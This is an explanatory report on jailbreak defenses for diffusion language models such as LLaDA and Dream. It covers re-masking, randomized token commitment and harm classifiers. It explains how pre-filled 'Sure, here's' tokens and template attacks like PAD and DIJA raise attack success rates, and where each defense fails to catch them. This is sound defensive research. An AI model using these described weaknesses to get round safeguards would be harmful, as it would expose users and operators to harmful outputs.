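# Re-masking and step-level self-correction as safety defenses for diffusion language models

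## How diffusion language models write text, and why early tokens affect safety

A diffusion language model writes an answer by filling in blanks over several passes. Most chatbots are instead *autoregressive*, which means they predict one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion model starts with all blanks, guesses every one at once, keeps the most probable guesses, and repeats. It can fill positions in any order, so the last word of an answer may be in place before the first.

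A diffusion language model has a half-finished answer at every step, so a safety system could inspect it, erase the parts that look dangerous and have the model write them again. Several research groups have built defenses on this idea since 2025. The way the model fills in its blanks determines when such a defense has to act.

### From blanks to text

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch and that most of the safety research now uses. For each training text, they drew a masking ratio *t* at random between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability *t*, and trained the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. They trained LLaDA this way on 2.3 trillion tokens, and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers in which they masked only the answers.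 The visible tokens always came from the original text, so the model was never trained on a draft with a wrong token in it.

To generate an answer, the user picks its length and the number of denoising steps. The model receives the prompt followed by one mask token for each position in the answer. At each step, it predicts tokens for all masked positions in parallel and assigns each prediction a probability. The sampler (the program that runs the model step by step) keeps some of these predictions and discards the rest, leaving their positions masked. If time runs from 1 (all masks) down to 0 (no masks), a step from time *t* to time *s* discards a fraction *s/t* of the new predictions.

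LLaDA keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, meaning the highest probability for the chosen token, although in theory the choice of which to keep should be random. This is its commitment rule. Tokens kept under the rule are called committed tokens, and every later step uses them as context. When no masks remain, the sampler cuts the text at the first end-of-answer marker, as *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes.

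In this invented example, a model answers whether a museum opens on Mondays by filling eight positions in four steps, committing two tokens per step.

| Step | Masks before | Tokens committed | Draft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | "on", "Mondays" | _ _ _ _ on Mondays _ _ |
| 2 | 6 | "No", "it" | No it _ _ on Mondays _ _ |
| 3 | 4 | "is", "closed" | No it is closed on Mondays _ _ |
| 4 | 2 | "all", "year" | No it is closed on Mondays all year |

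At step 1 the model predicts a token for all eight positions. Suppose it predicts "open" for the fourth position at 48%, while "on" and "Mondays" are both above 90%. The sampler keeps "on" and "Mondays" and discards "open". At step 3 the model predicts the fourth position again, with "No it" now in place, and gets "closed". If the sampler had committed "Yes" at step 2, the fourth position would very likely have become "open", and no later step could have changed the "Yes". In the formal description of the process, a committed token stays unchanged with probability exactly 1. LLaDA's algorithm achieves the same effect by giving committed tokens a confidence of 1, so they never rank among the least confident. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends the model to images, uses the same rule.

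Pure confidence ranking can make the sampler commit far too many end-of-answer markers. Nie and colleagues padded short answers with these markers during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model predicts them with great confidence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 72.0% when tokens were committed at random. Writing in blocks fixed this. The sampler completes one block of the answer before starting the next, and uses the confidence rule only within the current block. With blocks of 32 tokens, accuracy was 73.8%. In the museum example, blocks of four would have forced the sampler to finish "No it is closed" before starting "on Mondays".

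Safety papers use very different block sizes. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) split a 128-token answer into four blocks. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran LLaDA with the whole answer as a single block.

### Two meanings of "remasking"

Papers in this field use "remasking" both for discarding a prediction before it is committed and for masking a committed token again. LLaDA's "low-confidence remasking" does only the first. The sampler discards some of the predictions from each pass, and those positions stay masked. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, notes the limitation that LLaDA's rules score only positions that were still masked when the step began. It proposes tracking the highest confidence each position has reached so far.

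The other operation takes a token that the sampler has already committed, and that later predictions have relied on, and turns it back into a mask. Only this operation could repair an unsafe draft. Li and colleagues use "remasking" for both operations in one system. Their "Stochastic Annealing Remasking" changes which new predictions the sampler keeps, while their "Block Remask" reopens finished text. To avoid ambiguity, this report calls the choice of which predictions to keep a commitment rule, and uses "re-masking" only for reopening committed tokens.

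### Models, attackers and judges

Nearly all the experiments use four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5, Dream-7B and MMaDA. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B after further training on preferences between answers. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model. MMaDA handles images as well as text, and the tested version builds on LLaDA with heavy extra training for long chains of reasoning.

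Diffusion language models differ widely in how safe they are without any added defense. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of 3.3% for Dream, 24.0% for LLaDA, 27.4% for LLaDA-1.5 and 72.8% for MMaDA. They speculate that Dream's safety comes from Qwen and that MMaDA lost its safety because of its reasoning training.

Li and colleagues distinguish two levels of attacker access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts. A partial white-box attacker can also see the model's output scores, or can write into the token sequence from which generation starts. Template attacks need this write access because they fix part of the answer's text in advance and leave the model to fill the gaps. The two template attacks in general use are PAD and DIJA. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes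 both as white-box, without the qualifier "partial".

Whether a service lets users place text inside the answer matters more than the label. The operator of a hosted chatbot can forbid it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can always do it, but can also switch off any defense in the sampler, so template attacks are mainly a problem for services that offer fill-in-the-gap writing as a feature. The defender has full access to the model's scores and hidden states (the vectors it computes internally for each position). Li and colleagues require the defender to leave harmless requests alone and add almost no delay.

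The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the answer as harmful. The judge is usually another language model, and changing the judge can change the ASR more than adding a defense does. For LLaDA on WildJailbreak, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 7.8% with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Human readers got 22.5% on a sample of 200, but they checked only whether the model had tried to refuse, not whether the answer could do harm.

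Lee and colleagues report a headline figure of 35.8% for Dream under DIJA on requests from the JailbreakBench test set. This is the average of two judges' results, 64.3% and 7.3%, and is far from both.

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable, so an ASR is worth comparing only with others from the same test. For the same model, attack and set of requests (LLaDA, DIJA, StrongREJECT), Lee and colleagues report an ASR of 89.0%, while Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report 8.6% in *Beyond Token Positions*. Both teams used a version of Llama Guard as a judge, and Lee and colleagues' version gives 89.1% by itself. The teams probably ran the attack with different templates or settings, and the judge may also account for some of the gap.

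### What the first tokens do to the rest

The most direct evidence that early tokens affect safety comes from experiments that fix them in advance. Li and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B plainly harmful requests that it normally refuses and made each answer begin with "Sure, here's", which raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 76.9 points. For the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, they fixed the first token as "Sorry", which lowered ASR by 24.3 points.

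The disguised requests succeed only about 24% of the time to begin with, and "Sorry" eliminated nearly all of those successes, so its effect could not have been much larger. The results therefore don't show that "Sure" is three times as powerful as "Sorry".

In a further test, Li and colleagues forced "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run. The earlier the insertion, the lower the ASR. An early insertion cut ASR by about 22.6 points more than one in the middle of the run, when the word had almost no effect. They call this effect of timing *denoising-path dependence*.

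These tests always placed "Sorry" at the first position, so they don't show whether its effect came from its position or from being committed early. Position might explain most of the effect, since refusals in autoregressive models were already known to depend on the first few words of the answer. Wang and colleagues separated the two factors by planting a phrase before denoising began, so that it was always the earliest commitment, and varying its position in a 128-token answer. They gave the instruction-tuned models, which normally refuse, a phrase of compliance, and the base models, which have had no such tuning, a phrase of refusal. The table gives the ASR in percent.

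| Model and planted phrase | No phrase | At the start | One-eighth in | One-quarter in | Halfway | Three-quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, compliance | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream-7B-Instruct, compliance | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream-7B-Base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

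A phrase's position in the answer clearly matters a lot. But on LLaDA, a phrase placed three-quarters of the way through the answer, a position an autoregressive model would reach only late in generation, still raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.3% to 29.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens fixed early in generation influence the outcome wherever they appear in the answer. This fits the LLaDA results well but the Dream results less well, since most of the effect on Dream is gone when the phrase is placed halfway through the answer.

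In a second experiment, on a mix of 100 harmful prompts, they waited until a chosen step, looked for a position where the model's top prediction was "sorry" or "can't", and committed only that token. Doing this in the first few steps lowered ASR. The benefit faded after about step 8 for the base models and was gone by steps 16 to 32 for the instruction-tuned ones.

Why should a single token have such a hold? Part of the answer probably lies in LLaDA's training, where every visible token was correct. A model with that history has had no practice in treating a committed "Sure" as a mistake, and the natural reading of an answer that contains "Sure" is that the rest of it complies. (Some groups have since trained models on deliberately contaminated drafts for this reason.)

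Lee and colleagues tracked whether risky tokens stayed risky after the model committed to them. They ran LLaDA on harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and scored each token in the first block by how closely its hidden state aligned with a "harmful" direction. A token counted as risky if its score at commitment exceeded a threshold taken from harmless text. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of risky tokens were still risky 32 steps later, and 72% after 96 steps. In failed jailbreaks, 64% were still risky after 32 steps and 60% after 96.

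The words cannot change during this time, so the measure tracks the model's internal representation of a fixed word as the text around it fills in. The surrounding text brought the score back below the threshold for at least a fifth of the tokens, but not for most. I think the results for failed jailbreaks are more interesting, because they show that most of an answer's risky tokens can stay above the threshold to the end even when the answer is a refusal.

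### Denoising also pushes the other way

He and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. They attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The attack succeeded on only 16% of requests, compared with roughly 50% in earlier work on the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they made the diffusion model write strictly from left to right, which is not how it normally runs. In the intermediate drafts, they found that fragments such as "Sure" often appeared in early steps and were later replaced by a refusal.

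To measure this they define a distance to safety at step *t*, counting down to 0:

D(x_t) = 1 − P(x_t is safe)

They estimate this distance by sampling several texts at each step and measuring the share that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Averaged over 100 prompts, the distance falls as denoising proceeds. They see the same trend on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They then *assume* that every step shrinks the distance by some factor α_t below 1, so that D(x_{t−1}) ≤ α_t · D(x_t). If an attack leaves the draft at distance δ with *k* steps to go, the final distance is at most δ · α_1 · α_2 · … · α_k. Over 32 steps, a distance of 1 would shrink to about 0.03 with a factor of 0.9 at each step, but only to about 0.72 with a factor of 0.99.

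The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, and a falling average does not prove that each draft gets safer at each step. The phrase list is also a crude measure of safety. Wang and colleagues print an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" but complies in full after the planted phrase, and the list would count it as safe. Early drafts may also be too garbled to contain a whole refusal phrase, in which case some of the fall in the average reflects better grammar.

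Still, the downward trend is probably real, and it is compatible with the forcing experiments. Under the standard procedure, a committed "Sure" cannot change, so a "Sure" that disappears must have been a prediction that the sampler had not yet kept. The suppression that He and colleagues describe therefore works only on positions that are still masked, where each pass gives a safety-trained model another chance to predict a refusal.

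Wang and colleagues traced the first 16 positions of each answer and recorded whether a refusal word was ever the model's top prediction. In LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98% of cases, but the sampler committed one in only 4.1%. In safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. The refusal signal also lasted an average of 21.3 consecutive steps in safe answers, compared with 7.4 in unsafe ones. Dream showed the same pattern. The models therefore nearly always predicted a refusal at some point, but in unsafe answers it usually didn't last long enough for the sampler to commit it.

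In a few disguised requests, Li and colleagues observed that a deep layer of LLaDA gave high probability to both "sorry" and "Here", at different positions, within the first three steps. The token the sampler commits first becomes context for predicting the other. If "sorry" comes first, later steps tend to reinforce the refusal, and the distance to safety shrinks much as He and colleagues assume. If "Here" comes first, the factors α_t may stay close to 1 for the rest of the run, in which case He and colleagues' inequality provides almost no guarantee.

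A change to the commitment rule, such as the randomness that DiffuGuard adds, therefore has to take effect within roughly the first eight to sixteen steps of the runs tested here. A harmful answer is easier to detect in later steps, when more of the text is filled in, but the standard sampler cannot change the tokens that made it harmful.

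## Adding randomness to which tokens are kept first

DiffuGuard's first module adds a random number to each prediction's confidence before the sampler chooses which predictions to keep, so the most confident ones aren't always kept. Li and colleagues call this *stochastic annealing remasking*, where "annealing" means that the random part shrinks as generation goes on. Only DiffuGuard's other module, which audits and repairs the first block, re-masks tokens that have already been kept.

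### Why refusals lose under the standard rule

Suppose that, on a disguised harmful request, LLaDA predicts "Here" with a confidence of 0.9 and "sorry" with 0.7 at different positions in the same early step, and the sampler can keep only one. The standard greedy rule always keeps "Here", and the confidence in "sorry" will probably fall at the next step. Li and colleagues argue that the greedy rule cuts off safe answers in this way before they can develop.

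Wang and colleagues' traces of LLaDA's unsafe answers support this argument. In nearly all of them, a refusal word was available at some point, and a different order of commitment could have kept it.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model sample less probable tokens more often, is an obvious way to add variety, but Li and colleagues call it "completely ineffective" against jailbreaks. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from a template attack that they counted as successful if it worked at any of five temperatures. However, *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to get varied solutions to math and coding problems, gives a good theoretical reason to expect the same result.

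When the temperature is above zero, the standard sampler draws a candidate token for every masked position and then commits the candidate with the highest model probability. An improbable candidate survives only if no other position has produced a more probable one. Suppose there are *m* masked positions with identical, independent predictions, and each draws its top token with probability *c*. The chance of committing anything other than the top token is then

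(1 − c)^m

Jeon and colleagues give an example with 128 positions and a vocabulary of 20 tokens, in which the top token has a probability of 10% and the other 19 share the remaining 90%. A sampler that picked a position first and then drew a token there would commit one of the other 19 tokens 90% of the time. The standard sampler commits one of them at the first step with a probability of about 0.00014%. Even at infinite temperature, where all 20 tokens are equally likely, that probability is only 0.14%.

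Real predictions are neither identical nor independent, so these exact numbers don't apply to them. But Jeon and colleagues saw the same pattern when LLaDA solved GSM8K problems, where higher temperatures barely increased the share of committed tokens that were not the model's top choice. The confidence ranking filters out most of the variety that temperature creates, and DiffuGuard instead adds randomness to the ranking.

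### The score and the schedule

At each step, DiffuGuard gives every masked position *i* a score:

score_i = (1 − α) · confidence_i + α · R_i

R_i is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The sampler keeps the positions with the highest scores. Setting α = 0 gives the standard greedy rule, and with α = 1 confidence has no effect. In the published algorithm, the token at each position is still the model's top prediction, so the random term affects only which positions the sampler commits first.

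Implementations should use probabilities as the confidences. Li and colleagues call them "logits" in one place, meaning the raw scores that a model produces before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores can be far larger than 1, in which case R would have little effect.

Suppose only one of the two words from before can be kept, and α = 0.3. "Here" starts with 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "sorry" with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and each gains up to 0.3 from its random number. "Sorry" is kept if its random number exceeds the other by more than 0.14 / 0.3, or about 0.47. The chance that one uniform random number exceeds another by more than *d* is (1 − d)² / 2, which is 14% here. At α = 0.7, the lead of "Here" shrinks to 0.06 and the maximum random gain grows to 0.7, so the required margin falls to about 0.09 and "sorry" is kept 42% of the time.

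The value of α falls in a straight line over the run:

α_n = α_0 · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

Here *n* is the current step, *N* is the total number of steps, and α_0 is the starting value, which the operator chooses. The table shows the same two words over a 64-step run, on the artificial assumption that their confidences stay at 0.9 and 0.7.

| Step | α, starting at 0.3 | "sorry" wins | α, starting at 0.7 | "sorry" wins |
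|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 14% | 0.70 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.27 | 10% | 0.62 | 39% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 32 | 0.15 | 0% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With a starting value of 0.3, the chance that a random draw closes a 0.2 gap in confidence falls to zero at step 29 and stays there. This reduces safety very little, since forcing "Sorry" into an answer halfway through a run had almost no effect.

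A real step has many more than two candidates. In the main DiffuGuard tests, the sampler fills 128 positions in 64 steps, so it keeps two tokens per step. At the first step, all 128 positions are candidates. Suppose that "Here" and "sorry" are as before and the other 126 predictions each have a confidence of 0.2. At α = 0.3, none of the 126 can outscore either word, so the sampler keeps "Here" and "sorry", as the greedy rule would. At α = 0.7, a few of the 126 will almost certainly draw random numbers close to 1. On average, the 126 take nearly three-quarters of the places, while "sorry" gets one about 23% of the time and "Here" about 31%.

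Strong randomness delays the compliant word, but mostly by keeping low-confidence tokens first. Those tokens become permanent context for everything generated after them, so the randomness lowers output quality.

### What the randomness buys and what it costs

Li and colleagues first measured the trade-off by gradually adding randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep and computing the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model (here LLaMA-2-7B) predicts it. On all four models they tested, ASR fell and perplexity rose as randomness increased. They then varied α_0 in the annealed version. The table gives their results for LLaDA in percent, with GSM8K accuracy as the measure of quality.

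| Commitment rule | WildJailbreak ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.95 | 74.7 |
| Annealed, α_0 = 0.3 | 21.00 | 71.7 |
| Annealed, α_0 = 0.6 | 14.55 | 70.7 |
| Annealed, α_0 = 0.9 | 13.35 | 67.3 |
| Fully random | 20.65 | 63.9 |

Li and colleagues list α_0 = 0.3 for LLaDA, which looks like a poor choice. It lowers both accuracy and ASR by 3 points. Raising α_0 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by only another 0.9 points and ASR by another 6.5. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points and ASR by just 1.2.

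At 0.3 the module also reduces ASR less than Self-reminder, a defense that adds a few sentences about refusing harmful requests to the system prompt. Self-reminder alone brought LLaDA's ASR on the same requests down to 16.0%, and the two defenses together brought it down to 8.5%.

The shrinking schedule seems to help. When Li and colleagues held α at 0.3 for the whole run, GSM8K accuracy was 67.6%, about 4 points lower than when α started at 0.3 and fell to zero. Late randomness evidently makes the text worse, and the timing experiments suggest it would add little protection.

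Fully random commitment gives an ASR of 20.65%, well above the 13.35% for α_0 = 0.9. This is odd, because if randomness makes the model safer, removing confidence from the ranking altogether should give the lowest ASR. The result is also hard to reconcile with the introduction to the DiffuGuard paper, where Li and colleagues put the benefit of randomness on WildJailbreak at about 10.3%, since the greedy and fully random rules in the table differ by only 3.3 points.

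One possible explanation is that refusals need the ranking to give some weight to confidence. If two of 128 positions are chosen purely at random, any given position has a 1.6% chance of being committed at the first step. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, "sorry" would be chosen about 7% of the time at α = 0.9, because its confidence still gives it an advantage over the 126 weak candidates. A noisy ranking would then be better than no ranking because it weakens the advantage of "Here" over "sorry" without eliminating the advantage both have over filler. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested directly.

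Some of the measured safety may also come from broken text. The judge's instructions in these tests class "filler, irrelevant, or deflecting content" as a safe refusal, so an answer garbled by randomness would count as a success for the defense. Garbling probably doesn't explain most of the effect on LLaDA. The model still solves 67% of math problems, so it is writing coherently, and the fully random rule, which damages accuracy most, has a higher ASR than two of the three annealed settings.

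The accuracy lost to randomness also depends on the model and how it generates text. In Nie and colleagues' original tests of LLaDA, random commitment reduced the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 64.7% to 52.3%. On the instruction-tuned model, it scored only 1.8 points below the confidence rule with blocks. An accuracy figure from one configuration is therefore a poor guide to the loss an operator would see with other settings.

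### Dream and the question of which setting was used

Dream's ASR on WildJailbreak is only 3.3% without any defense, which leaves little room for improvement. Raising α_0 from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered ASR by half a point, from 2.35% to 1.85%, but reduced GSM8K accuracy by more than 4 points, from 76.4% to 72.1%.

Li and colleagues list α_0 = 0.7 as Dream's setting in their main experiments. Their main WildJailbreak result for Dream is 2.35%, which is identical to the result for 0.3 in the sensitivity test. The results for 0.6 and 0.9 are 2.00% and 1.85%, so a run at 0.7 should have landed somewhere near those. The main result probably comes from a run at 0.3, and the listed value is probably a mistake. (The figures for the PAD attack can't settle the matter, since Dream's main PAD result matches none of the three settings.)

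The difference matters to anyone who copies the published settings, because a sampler that starts at 0.7 is much more random than one that starts at 0.3. Lee and colleagues ran DiffuGuard in what they call its default configuration and counted an answer as broken if it was empty, repeated tokens more than three times, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Depending on the attack and the set of requests, between 1% and 9% of answers were broken on LLaDA and between 77% and 97% on Dream. For one attack on Dream that puts a long jailbreak text before the request, the share of broken answers rose from 0% without a defense to 89% with DiffuGuard.

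A high α_0 might be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason if Li and colleagues' own test is right, since Dream still solved 72% of math problems with α_0 at 0.9. Lee and colleagues also ran the whole system, including the repair module, and split the answer into blocks. Their result is a warning about DiffuGuard on Dream, but it doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

### Template attacks

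This module can affect attacks that disguise the request. Li and colleagues removed the modules one at a time to measure what each contributes. On WildJailbreak, the randomized rule accounted for the entire reduction in ASR. Without it, LLaDA's ASR returned to the undefended 23.95%, while removing the audit-and-repair module changed nothing. The pattern is nearly the reverse under the two template attacks. The table gives ASR in percent.

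| Defense | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.65 | 98.65 | 99.23 | 99.23 |
| Randomized commitment only | 90.00 | 98.08 | 98.08 | 80.19 |
| Audit and repair only | 63.08 | 51.92 | 34.62 | 8.08 |
| Both | 59.62 | 51.92 | 34.04 | 7.71 |

On LLaDA, randomized commitment alone lowers ASR by 3.7 points under PAD and 0.6 points under DIJA. Even the 3.7-point drop may be partly chance, because Li and colleagues report two results for the full system on LLaDA under PAD, with the same listed α_0, that differ by 2.5 points (59.62% in this test and 62.12% in the sensitivity test).

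The 19-point drop for Dream under DIJA is the only sizable effect. Wang and colleagues found that a planted phrase influences Dream less than LLaDA when it appears later in the answer, which might make it easier for Dream to refuse. But PAD also spreads its fixed text through the answer, and Dream's ASR hardly changed under that attack.

The ablation results for another attack, AutoDAN, need more caution. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts. The ablation table's AutoDAN figure for DiffuGuard matches the main table's figure for DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder. On LLaDA, the main table gives 31.5% for DiffuGuard alone and 16.7% for the combination, so some of the protection attributed to DiffuGuard's modules in the ablation appears to have come from Self-reminder's added instruction.

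The module's results against templates are weak because it ranks only masked positions, and text that the attacker has written into the answer is not masked. In the museum example from the previous section, suppose a user had fixed "Yes" as the first word before generation began. The sampler could fill the other seven positions in any of 5,040 orders, and the answer would still start with "Yes". The model would also condition on "Yes" at every prediction, including the first, so it could not start a refusal before "Yes" was in place.

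Randomness can still make a refusal word appear sooner in one of the gaps. This helps little when the fixed text around the gap already lays out a compliant answer, because the model can write "I'm sorry" in one gap and supply the harmful details in the next. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) likewise describe DIJA as bypassing refusals that apply to the whole response, and they train their model to stop wherever harmful content appears.

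## Checking a partial draft for harm

A defense that erases and rewrites part of an answer must decide which answers to rewrite, because rewriting every answer would waste computation and risk spoiling harmless ones. Two published defenses make this decision once, after the model finishes the first block. DiffuGuard compares the user's prompt with a stripped-down version of it. The defense by Lee and colleagues runs a small classifier on the text the model has written so far.

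### DiffuGuard compares two prompts

Li and colleagues treat a template attack as a harmful request plus a template that follows or surrounds it. They expect the model to react to the bare request as harmful, and the template to shift the model's hidden states away from that reaction. Their check, *Safety Divergence*, measures the size of that shift.

The system first runs the model once on the bare request and averages the output-layer hidden states over all token positions, which gives a vector h_origin. It then takes the same kind of average from the first denoising step on the full prompt, which gives h_full. The Safety Divergence is the cosine distance between the two:

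SD = 1 − (h_origin · h_full) / (‖h_origin‖ ‖h_full‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so SD is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The system repairs the first block if SD reaches 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

This example uses vectors with two components, though real hidden states have thousands. Suppose the bare request gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the full prompt gives (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and SD is 0.04, so the system leaves the block alone. If the full prompt gives (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and SD is 0.4, which triggers a repair.

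In Li and colleagues' algorithm, both vectors come from the prompt, so SD doesn't depend on anything the model has written, although they describe it as a score for the finished block. In a template attack, the full prompt includes the text that the attacker fixed inside the answer, so SD reflects that text. It doesn't reflect what the model writes in the gaps, so it is the same whether the model refuses or complies.

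The score is also available at the first step, but the system acts on it only after the first block. In the main LLaDA tests, that block was the whole 128-token answer, so the sampler ran 64 steps on a draft even when the score already warranted a rewrite.

### Separating the request from the template

Li and colleagues' algorithm splits the prompt into request and template, but their paper gives no method for this step. The split is trivial in an experiment because the researchers start with a list of harmful requests and add the templates themselves. A deployed system receives only the combined prompt, so anyone who wants to use the check there would have to look for a rule in the published code or write one.

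If a service has users type a message in one field and pre-fill parts of the answer in another, it could simply treat the message as the request and the pre-filled text as the template. This rule would suit the examples in the DiffuGuard paper, where a plainly worded request comes before the template. When text and gaps are mixed in a single message, the system would probably need another model to extract the request, and that model's mistakes would directly affect the score.

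Another group's retest gives some reason to worry about this. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) ran DiffuGuard's published pipeline on LLaDA as a baseline for their own detector. The attack success rate rose from 67.2% to 70.0% under the PAD attack and fell from 97.1% to 94.3% under DIJA. Li and colleagues had measured drops of 34 and 47 points.

If the pipeline had no separate bare request to compare with, the check would never have fired, which would explain the result. But the two tests also differed in answer length, judge and commitment rule, and on Dream the same pipeline lowered ASR under PAD from 39.4% to zero. (That zero may owe something to broken text, since Hazimeh and colleagues leave invalid answers out of the count and Lee and colleagues found that most of DiffuGuard's answers on Dream were broken.)

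### Prompts without a template

When a prompt has no template, the bare request and the full prompt are the same text, so the two vectors are identical and SD is exactly 0, however harmful the request is. This assumes that the system averages over the same positions both times. Li and colleagues' description could also mean that the second average includes the masked answer, in which case plain prompts would score somewhat above 0.

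The check seems not to fire on disguised requests written in ordinary prose, such as a role-play with the harmful question worked into the story. Removing the audit changed nothing on WildJailbreak, whose disguised requests are of this kind, or on AutoDAN's prompts when the model was LLaDA.

A system could try to extend the check to prose by extracting the core request from the story around it. But a harmless question with two paragraphs of background would differ from its extracted core too, so the threshold would have to distinguish harmless background from a story that hides a harmful request.

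Because of the guaranteed zero, an ordinary question can't trigger the check, so the existing false-alarm tests mostly measure DiffuGuard's other module. Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on 500 harmless requests written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and on standard benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding, and found no significant damage. A test of the check itself would use harmless templates, such as a thank-you letter with the greeting and closing already in place. These templates also move the hidden states, and the formula doesn't account for whether the movement is toward harm. Li and colleagues report no scores for such prompts.

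This matters for the threshold. The table gives ASR in percent at three thresholds, with the result for DiffuGuard without the audit for comparison.

| Model and attack | No audit | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 90.00 | 88.46 | 66.73 | 59.62 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.08 | 96.15 | 55.96 | 51.92 |
| Dream, PAD | 98.08 | 75.00 | 46.15 | 31.15 |
| Dream, DIJA | 80.19 | 54.23 | 21.92 | 6.94 |

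On LLaDA, a threshold of 0.3 gives almost no protection and 0.2 gives most of it, so the attack prompts must score mainly between the two. If the lowest threshold catches every DIJA prompt and repair works equally well on all of them, about 87% do. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 appears not to affect harmless prompts without a template, which score zero at any threshold. Its effect on a service whose users fill in forms and letters is unknown.

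### A classifier that reads the draft

Lee and colleagues avoid the split by looking at what the model has written. When the first 32-token block is complete, their system averages the hidden states of its committed tokens at one layer (layer 18 for LLaDA, layer 20 for Dream). A logistic regression turns this average h̄ into an estimated probability that the draft is unsafe:

p = σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

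The classifier has about 4,000 parameters: one weight for each component of the hidden state, plus a constant *b*. Lee and colleagues trained it on data from WildJailbreak, which contains direct harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless ones that resemble them. In principle, the classifier can detect a jailbreak written as ordinary prose and avoid flagging a harmless template. Safety Divergence can't do either, because of how it is designed.

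The system rewrites the block if *p* reaches a threshold, which is 0.12 for LLaDA, 0.25 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.387 for Dream. On LLaDA, the system therefore rewrites a draft even when the classifier assigns it an 88% probability of being safe.

A low threshold makes some sense when the classifier receives only an average. The score is linear, so the score of the average equals the average of the individual tokens' scores. Suppose harmful tokens score +6 and harmless ones −3. With four harmful tokens among 32, the average is −1.875 and *p* is 0.13, just enough to trigger a rewrite on LLaDA. With three, *p* is 0.10 and the draft passes. At a threshold of 0.5, triggering a rewrite would require eleven harmful tokens.

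This dilution may matter less than it seems. Hazimeh and colleagues use similar linear classifiers on averaged states, and they also tried a small transformer that takes each position's state as a separate input. The transformer let fewer attacks through but refused more harmless requests. When the thresholds were adjusted so that both classifiers refused equally often on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to look dangerous, the average attack success rate was 3.0% with the transformer and 3.3% with the linear classifier.

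### What an AUROC of 0.99 means

Lee and colleagues report that their classifier reaches an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

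Suppose three harmful drafts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and two harmless drafts score 0.3 and 0.05. The harmful draft scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.988 means the classifier scores the harmless draft higher in about 1.2% of pairs.

The figure covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at 0.12. It also depends on the drafts in the test, which Lee and colleagues don't specify. Hazimeh and colleagues' results show that the choice of test data can matter a lot. They trained a prompt-only classifier for Dream on plainly worded requests. On such requests it has an AUROC of 0.9998, and it labels 99% of held-out ones correctly. But 79% of DIJA attacks still succeeded against it, as did 89% of attacks by ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a piece of code, a table or a story.

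Some direct evidence indicates that Lee and colleagues' detector flags drafts under attack. Removing it from their defense on LLaDA raised the attack success rate under DIJA from 63.4% to 84.0%, so the detector must have flagged at least a fifth of the drafts.

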